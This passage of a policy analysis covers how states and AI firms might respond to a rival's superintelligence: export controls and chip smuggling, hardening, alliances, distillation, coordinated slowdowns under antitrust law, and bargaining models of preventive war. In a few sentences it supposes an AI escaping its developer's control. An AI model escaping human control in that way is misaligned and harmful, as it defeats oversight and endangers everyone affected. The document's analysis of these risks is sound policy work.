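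The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The commerce secretary judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At the same time, BIS formally scrapped most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights. Washington had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

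#### What the controls have achieved

China is short of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main obstacle is a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

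Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The estimate combines evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence of dealers selling them inside China. One American indictment accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

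The middle estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 percent of the world's, so the controls fail to stop many chips but still leave China far behind. *Diversion and resale* covers only chips that physically entered the country. Better enforcement would be difficult because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the controls assume that somebody can verify where chips end up and who uses them, but provide no way to do so.

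It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody knows how far behind China would be without them. China has perhaps an eighth of the world's computing power, yet its models have trailed by an average of only seven months. One explanation is that following takes less computing power than leading, because a laggard can learn from published research, distil the leader's models and skip the leader's failed experiments. If so, the shortage would slow China much more during a recursion, when the leader would publish little and progress would depend on how many AI researchers each side could run. Nobody has tested this reasoning.

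#### Pushing the target towards self-sufficiency

Denying a rival chips gives it a strong reason to make its own. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Shortages have also pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

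China evidently does not want to depend on American chips, though earlier American restrictions may be one reason why. Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington relaxed its rules, and James reports that domestic chips took over the Chinese market. This weakens the argument, made by some opponents of the controls, that the United States should sell China chips to keep it dependent.

Supporters of the controls also doubt that China will become self-sufficient soon. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the delay to restrictions on chipmaking equipment and to China's unreliable, poorly documented chip software. The value of the controls therefore depends largely on when superintelligence might arrive. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease as production grows through 2030. If the decisive years come before then, the controls will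 constrain China when it matters most. If they come in the late 2030s, the United States may have used up its leverage early and may face a rival with its own supply chain.

### Hardening

A state can also prepare to survive a rival's superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this to the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper from the research institute RAND. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so its commanders need not fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-changing military AI. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to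 win the race or slow it down.

Hardening also makes a state less likely to attack in a panic over a doubtful intelligence report. If domination would be ten times as harmful as a preventive war, attacking becomes tempting once the probability of domination exceeds 10 percent. If hardening cut that harm to four times that of a war, the threshold would rise to 25 percent.

A resilient laggard might even overtake the leader. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) expects advanced AI to cause frequent accidents and argues that countries should compete on the benefits left after the damage. As an invented example, suppose AI brings two countries benefits worth 100 a year each. The leader loses 60 of that to accidents and misuse, and a better-prepared laggard that starts a year later loses 40. The leader nets 40 a year and the laggard 60, so the laggard's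 total matches the leader's three years after the leader started and exceeds it from then on. Jackson's argument concerns futures between abundance and catastrophe. If the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage in its first year, it could stop the laggard from ever catching up.

Some of the work is ordinary computer security. The AI-run attacks seen so far exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That may not last, since they also report that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and developers fixed it before attackers exploited it.

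China can do all of this with its own models, and can also make its nuclear deterrent harder to destroy. But some defences may alarm a rival, which may see even a missile shield as preparation for a first strike. A middle power can protect its power grid, banks and hospitals, which would be worth doing even if nobody ever built superintelligence. These protections would also help somewhat against an escaped AI, but they would not stop a much stronger army. A country whose defenders cannot use the best models will also struggle against attackers who can.

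### Aligning with the leader

Most states can get frontier AI only from abroad, and in June 2026 they learned how easily they could lose access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions and some trusted partners. Emmanuel Macron, France's president, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

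Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to combine several partial remedies, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Even if all other countries pooled their chips, they would have only about a ninth as much computing power as those two. Pooling would not produce a third AI superpower, but it could support useful regional models and keep skilled people from leaving.

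One remedy is a formal guarantee of access, though the history of satellite navigation suggests that allies may not trust it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. The commitment problem would make a promise about superintelligence even harder to trust.

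A country can also run open-weight models on chips within its own borders. Nobody abroad can switch off the version it has, though the developer can stop releasing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American tests that suggest how much capability such a country would give up. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to full compromise, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 would still be a capable tool for a defender, but Beijing could restrict future Chinese models as Washington restricted Anthropic's.

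Allying with the leader protects a state mainly against third parties. If the United States led, Australia could expect help against China but would have little defence against American pressure, and no alliance would protect it from an AI that escaped American control. China would have even less reason to ally with the United States, because it would be accepting the subordinate position it fears.

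A few middle powers have leverage because they supply chipmaking equipment. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. Washington has needed both countries' help to restrict exports to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how Washington offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands in return for adopting matching restrictions. In principle, these countries could also ask for guaranteed access to frontier models, or threaten to slow deliveries if the leader in AI behaved recklessly.

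Such a threat would hurt their own companies and invite retaliation, since the United States makes 41 percent of the equipment by value. It would also work slowly, because if ASML withheld a machine today, the supply of chips would fall only months or years later, and a leader already in a recursion could continue with the chips it had. These countries have the most leverage before a recursion begins, while the leader still needs their machines to make its next generation of chips.

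## What a threatened firm can do

A firm that fears a rival's superintelligence has fewer options than a government. It cannot legally use force, and its managers could go to prison if it broke into a competitor's network. Competition law limits what it may agree with rivals. If its board gave up a commercial lead for the public's sake, it would have to justify the decision to investors, who funded that lead and expect a return. The firm's own government can also overrule it.

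Firms can protect themselves in one way that states cannot, by owning part of the leader. Suppose a software company expects that if a certain AI developer reaches superintelligence first, the company will lose $50 billion in value and the developer's shares will triple. A $25 billion stake in the developer would gain $50 billion and cancel the loss. Google has hedged in this way. In early 2025 it owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, although its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Anyone has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since its stock-market debut in November 2026.

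A stake in the leader protects the owners' money but not the firm's independence or mission, and it would be worth little if the leader lost control of its system. The public gains nothing from the stake. A firm with billions invested in the leader may also have less reason to object when the leader is careless.

### Joining or buying the leader

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

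Such a promise mainly protects the public, since it removes one competitor when haste is most dangerous. It would serve OpenAI's mission but hurt its business. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and had good enough values. The promise might also be hard to keep legally, because a court could treat an agreement to stop competing as an ordinary antitrust violation.

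The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had published new principles that April. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as more personal and more political in tone. According to a comparison on index.vn, the new principles do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI seems not to have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

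The agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 are more binding. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the restructuring, says the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions, and that its nonprofit parent alone appoints the directors and can remove them. It is unclear whether helping a competitor would count as a safety decision. According to a commentary from The Fletcher School at Tufts University, a stock-market listing would increase the pressure on OpenAI to make money.

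Microsoft protected itself by contract. Its early agreements with OpenAI gave it no rights to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft could have lost access to the technology just as it became most valuable. Under new terms in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, permission to pursue AGI on its own, and rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

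These changes protect Microsoft much better than the original terms did, but their effect on the public is mixed. The old exclusion was meant to keep a commercial investor from getting AGI. Without it, a second company can use the most powerful models, which makes it harder for OpenAI to dominate alone but also means that another company could misuse them or lose control of them.

A laggard can also try to buy the leader. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI, and the board unanimously refused. After OpenAI restructured, it valued the nonprofit's holding at about $130 billion, a third more than Musk's group had offered. A company gets more expensive as it pulls ahead, so a laggard that wants to buy it should do so early, when it is least certain that it needs to. The benefit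 to the public depends on whether the new owner is more careful than the old one. A merger would leave one fewer competitor but put more power in one company's hands.

### Withholding inputs

American companies can usually choose their customers, although a monopolist that refuses to supply a rival, or several firms that refuse together, may break competition law. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where Anthropic does not offer its products. A Singapore subsidiary 60 percent owned by a Beijing parent would lose access even if the subsidiary did no business in China.

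Anthropic said it adopted the rule because Chinese law could force such customers to share data with intelligence services, and because the customers could use Claude to improve competing models. If the rule works, it therefore protects both the public and Anthropic's business. An Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which suggests that profit was not the company's only motive. But a customer that loses Claude can download a Chinese open-weight model instead, so the rule probably slows these customers only a little.

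American rivals can lose access too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use the model to build competing products. It said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests and comparisons. The cutoff mostly protected Anthropic, since OpenAI had capable models of its own.

A company that controls chips or data centres could do far more damage. Google designs AI chips and could refuse them to Anthropic, but in October 2025 it agreed to supply up to a million. Google earns money from the sale and, if Anthropic succeeds, from its stake in the company. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, accusing it of undermining OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California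 dismissed their antitrust claim but did not send the dispute to arbitration, which Microsoft had wanted.

### Copying by distillation

A firm that cannot buy the leader may still be able to imitate its model by training on the model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts might have passed for ordinary heavy users. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was copying American models.

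Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and both accusers compete with the companies they accuse and would gain from restrictions on those companies. The figures are also weak evidence of how much the copiers learned, because ten thousand well-chosen questions about programming might teach a model more than a million random ones.

Distillation protects the lagging firm's business cheaply, though it usually breaks the leading firm's terms of service. It also benefits the public by making a monopoly less likely. But Anthropic warned that the copies may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. Distillation also gives the leading firm a reason to keep its best models private, and outsiders would then know less about what those models can do.

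### Appealing to courts and governments

Musk also sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded, in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its original mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and the company completed it that October. Such a lawsuit can protect the public if it makes a company keep its promises, even when the person suing is a competitor. But it is a poor defence against a fast intelligence recursion, which might take months, because a major lawsuit takes years.

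Lobbying can be faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three American bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The bills would hold back Chinese developers that Amodei considers dangerous and that compete with Anthropic. Safety and commercial interest are both reasons to support the bills, so a legislator can't tell from the lobbying alone which motive matters more. A better test is whether a company also supports rules that would cost it money.

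### Slowing down and urging others to follow

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

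Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimate with the group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Delay according to Lifland (medians) | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
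| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively | 126 days |

The first estimate is so low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, the new model will benefit from what the researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than 2 to 3 days. The estimates for waiting periods assume companies apply them throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

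In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. If a runaway recursion needed six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate only 37 days because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These numbers are imprecise, but by either estimate Anthropic's measures alone would cause a delay of weeks at most.

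If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public is also safer, even if superintelligence arrives on the same date. The company may benefit too. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors clearly did not panic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

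Amodei hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit says they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages its rivals to join both races. The harm outweighs the benefit if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. This undercuts the argument that Anthropic has to lead.

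### The case for slowing down together

A firm that slows down alone may achieve nothing except losing its place. According to the evaluation group METR, cited in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the length of software tasks that AI can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if one company stopped completely for six weeks, a rival that kept working would finish with a model that could handle tasks about 27 percent longer than at the start. Anthropic has warned that a pause by one company would change who leads without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months, and no company did.

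In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

A joint slowdown could protect both the public and the firms, because each company would roughly keep its place in the market and all of them would have more time for safety research. This looked possible for a while in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, after Amodei published the first of his two essays on the subject. By 18 September the labs were facing a lawsuit.

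### The antitrust objection

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning the court does not consider justifications for them. If OpenAI and Google promised each other to stop developing new models for six months, a court could treat them like two oil companies that had agreed to pump less oil.

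Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but rivals may simply continue.
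- If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can order pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.
- If the companies sign a pact with each other, a court may find it illegal per se.

For a pause to work, companies would need firm promises, inspections and penalties so that they could trust each other. These same measures make a pause legally dangerous because they are all evidence of an agreement.

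A good motive might not protect a firm from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, since a catastrophe would harm people who had never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

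In *Buist v. Anthropic*, an early test from September 2026, four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow down. They claim that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions worth less (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on press reports and executives' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would not wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The companies can reply that publicly supporting a slower pace is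 different from agreeing on one, but the case may make other executives more cautious about what they say.

### Is a slowdown a cover for collusion?

Some critics think the companies want protection from competition more than they want safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

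The combination that troubles Ferguson matters more than either request alone. If only four companies slowed down, a newcomer or a Chinese developer could take their customers, so the pact would be a poor way to make money or to make AI safe. If regulation forced everyone else to slow down too, the pact would be safer for the public but also much more profitable for the four, because nobody could catch up. An effective slowdown would therefore look a lot like a cartel. To tell the difference, outsiders could check, for example, whether the companies open their safety work to independent inspectors and whether the restrictions end when the danger has passed.

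The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a general antitrust exemption but welcomed government guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that developers have already shown that they will not put safety first, and preferred regulation in advance.

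The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and they accepted comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). They can also review individual plans, but Just Security warns that this often takes months, which is too slow for urgent cooperation. Neither guidance nor a review would stop private lawsuits like *Buist*, since consumers don't need the agencies' permission to sue.

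Congress could go further. An earlier Lawfare article suggests protecting safety cooperation with an exemption modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Some senators tried to attach an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop. If a statute required every developer to halt when its models reached certain capabilities, a company that halted would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals.

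The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 creates no such duty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A statute would protect the public better and also shield companies from lawsuits, but an American law would not bind developers in China. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement between governments.

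## Why a threatened state might attack rather than bargain

Two governments will keep an agreement only while each prefers it to fighting. Such an agreement should be easy to find, because war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose a leader and a laggard are quarrelling over influence in a region worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting whoever wins. War is then worth 40 to each on average (0.5 × 100 − 10), so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 40.

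In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that bargains that both sides prefer to war exist under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things can stop rational states from reaching one. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Suppose two governments are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If both believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from fighting, and no split can give them both that much.

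A threatened state might also attack because of the commitment problem. A leader that will soon have a superintelligence can offer the laggard half the region today and take it back next year. The laggard knows this, and no treaty wording can prevent the leader from doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the canonical example of how a shift in power can make bargaining collapse into war even when both sides have complete information. Better intelligence-gathering would therefore not solve the problem by itself.

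When rivals want a prize that nobody can divide, such as sole control of a superintelligence, the obstacle to bargaining is again a commitment problem rather than a third kind of obstacle. They could draw lots for the prize, which would do less harm than a war, but the loser might not honour the draw.

### When no offer is good enough

A short calculation shows when the laggard would attack however generous the leader was. Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let

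- p1 be the laggard's chance of winning a war now
- p2 be its chance after the leader has superintelligence
- c be the cost of a war to the laggard, as a share of the prize
- d be the weight the laggard gives to the time after power has shifted, which leaves 1 − d for the time before.

If the laggard attacks now, it wins the prize for good with probability p1 and pays c, so attacking is worth p1 − c.

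If it waits, the best the leader can do is hand over the entire prize today. That is worth only 1 − d, because the leader can take the prize back once power has shifted. From then on the leader will offer just enough to make fighting pointless for the laggard, which is p2 − c, or nothing if p2 − c is negative. The laggard therefore attacks if

p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c)

With d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.1, the laggard attacks if its losses from war equal a tenth of the prize (c = 0.1), because attacking is worth 0.4 and waiting only 0.1. If c = 0.45, which represents nuclear retaliation, the laggard waits, because attacking is worth 0.05 and waiting is still worth 0.1. It prefers to attack only when c is below 0.4. A country's losses in a real nuclear war could exceed the value of any prize it might win, so 0.45 is a conservative figure.

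The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the leader will be dominant in two months, the laggard has little time to benefit from whatever it gets today, and d is close to 1. If the change takes twenty years, d is much lower. At d = 0.5, the leader's best offer is worth 0.5 to the laggard, which accepts it even when war would do it little damage.

For an attack to make sense, the laggard must also be strong now and expect to be weak soon. A middle power with no realistic chance of winning a war against the leader gains nothing by attacking, however frightened it is. China is strong enough to consider an attack, but it would be attacking a nuclear power. It also has nuclear weapons, so it may not expect to become weak. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an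 auction, in which each side bids by risking escalation. A weaker state can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome. If China expected its deterrent to keep p2 at 0.5, waiting would be worth 0.46 even with c = 0.1, and attacking only 0.4.

### If the attack might not end the project

Even if the laggard wins the war, the leader's AI project may continue, because copies of the model may survive somewhere else, and so may the engineers who built it. The calculations so far have left out this possibility. Let q be the chance that an attack ends the project for good, and suppose that otherwise the laggard loses c in the war and gains nothing. Attacking is then worth q × p1 − c. With the same numbers as before, attacking is worthwhile only if q is above 40 percent when c = 0.1, 60 percent when c = 0.2, and 80 percent when c = 0.3.

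An attack that delays a rival's superintelligence project by two years could let the threatened state catch up or negotiate from a better position. But the attack could also convince the rival to hide its next project, spread it over many sites and stop offering concessions.

The laggard also has to decide when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, questions whether intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The laggard would be acting on a forecast if it attacked early, but waiting might give the leader time to strengthen its defences with its AI.

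### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examined three scenarios in which the pressure to act early could lead to war. The newsletter writer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the study's four key variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, gives them roughly as follows, and each has a counterpart in the calculation above:

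- the expected shift in power, including its size (the fall from p1 to p2) and its speed (which affects d)
- how well the various kinds of preventive action would work (q)
- what they would cost (c)
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that a stronger rival would make excessive demands.

The formula takes the last of these for granted, since it assumes that a leader that can squeeze the laggard will always do so.

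Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find it most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Such a government might risk an attack if it also thought that its enemies were committed to destroying it and that it could attack without setting off a general war. Few governments are likely to hold all of these beliefs at once.

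The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. A monopolist would probably fight better, and it would know what AGI can do, whereas a laggard would be guessing. Suppose a monopolist has a 90 percent chance of winning now and expects 50 percent once its rival catches up. With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, attacking is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.46. Even at c = 0.45, which was high enough to keep the laggard from attacking, attacking is worth 0.45 and waiting about 0.15. The 90 percent figure is invented and would be far too high against a country with a working nuclear deterrent. Still, a laggard may face its greatest danger after the leader's breakthrough, when it starts to catch up.

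Other writers think war is more likely. Patell and Guest put Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme of views on its likelihood, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterring AI projects with sabotage, at the high extreme. Americans who want to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn them that if both assumptions are right, a rival has a strong reason to start a war before the race is over.

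Much of this disagreement depends on what governments will believe. According to Clark, their advisers face an uncomfortable choice, because officials who understand how powerful AI may become can prepare for it but may also become more willing to attack. The study recommends making attacks harder by dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare ones, which would lower q and raise c.

A laggard may also think it better to wait and copy the leader's research than to attack. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to put it to better use. They may even doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government with this plan would not expect p2 to be low, and an attack could destroy the research it hopes to copy.

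### Hidden programmes

In the simple calculation, everybody can see the shift in power coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the state knows they would attack before it finished the weapon and so never starts building it. If the state can hide the work, it may try to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

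Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival has secretly begun an intelligence recursion. Its spies look and find nothing. If they would have missed a real programme 80 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 26 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.94). If they would have missed it 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 4 percent (0.03 ÷ 0.73). A country with tight security and no programme can therefore look almost as dangerous as one that has a programme. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because it believed Iraq had weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

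Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing, so states also rely on spies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that China will watch American AI closely and argues that American security is probably not good enough to stop it. If Debs and Monteiro are right, this weakness has a benefit, because China is less likely to attack over a project that doesn't exist if it can see inside American projects. Better security would make models harder to steal, but it would also make such a mistaken attack more likely.

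Openness would not guarantee peace. It would prevent war only if a state gave up an investment when it saw that building would mean war. But AI companies have commercial reasons to keep building, and the same data centre can serve office workers and weapons designers. A lagging state with a perfect view of its rival's work might therefore still see recursive self-improvement begin.

### Calming the fear of being trampled

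Patell and Guest say that a lagging state most fears "trampling", in which a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not do this even if it could, a strategy they call "restraint". They argue that restraint serves the United States' own interests, because a war with a near-equal would be terrible for it even if it won.

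Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the laggard thinks that a restrained leader would leave it half the prize, and let t be its estimate of the chance of being trampled instead. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − t) × 0.5. With p1 = 0.5 and c = 0.1 as before, the laggard attacks only if t is above one third. At c = 0.2, it attacks only if t is above about 56 percent. Modest measures that reduced t from 40 to 30 percent could prevent a war in the first case, though the laggard would still be badly worried. The potential value of partial reassurance is also the most persuasive part of Patell and Guest's argument. Real rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and what it would do with it. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case restraint only has to last until they catch up.

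Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to bargaining. The power shift problem is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today may mean little to it once it has superintelligence. The type shift problem is that American intentions may change, because officials leave office or because power changes the people who have it. When Washington reversed its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese officials saw how quickly American policy can change.

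#### Promises and penalties

In Patell and Guest's model, even an aggressive leader keeps a public promise as long as the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefits. Other governments normally punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, but a country that dominates them may no longer need their cooperation.

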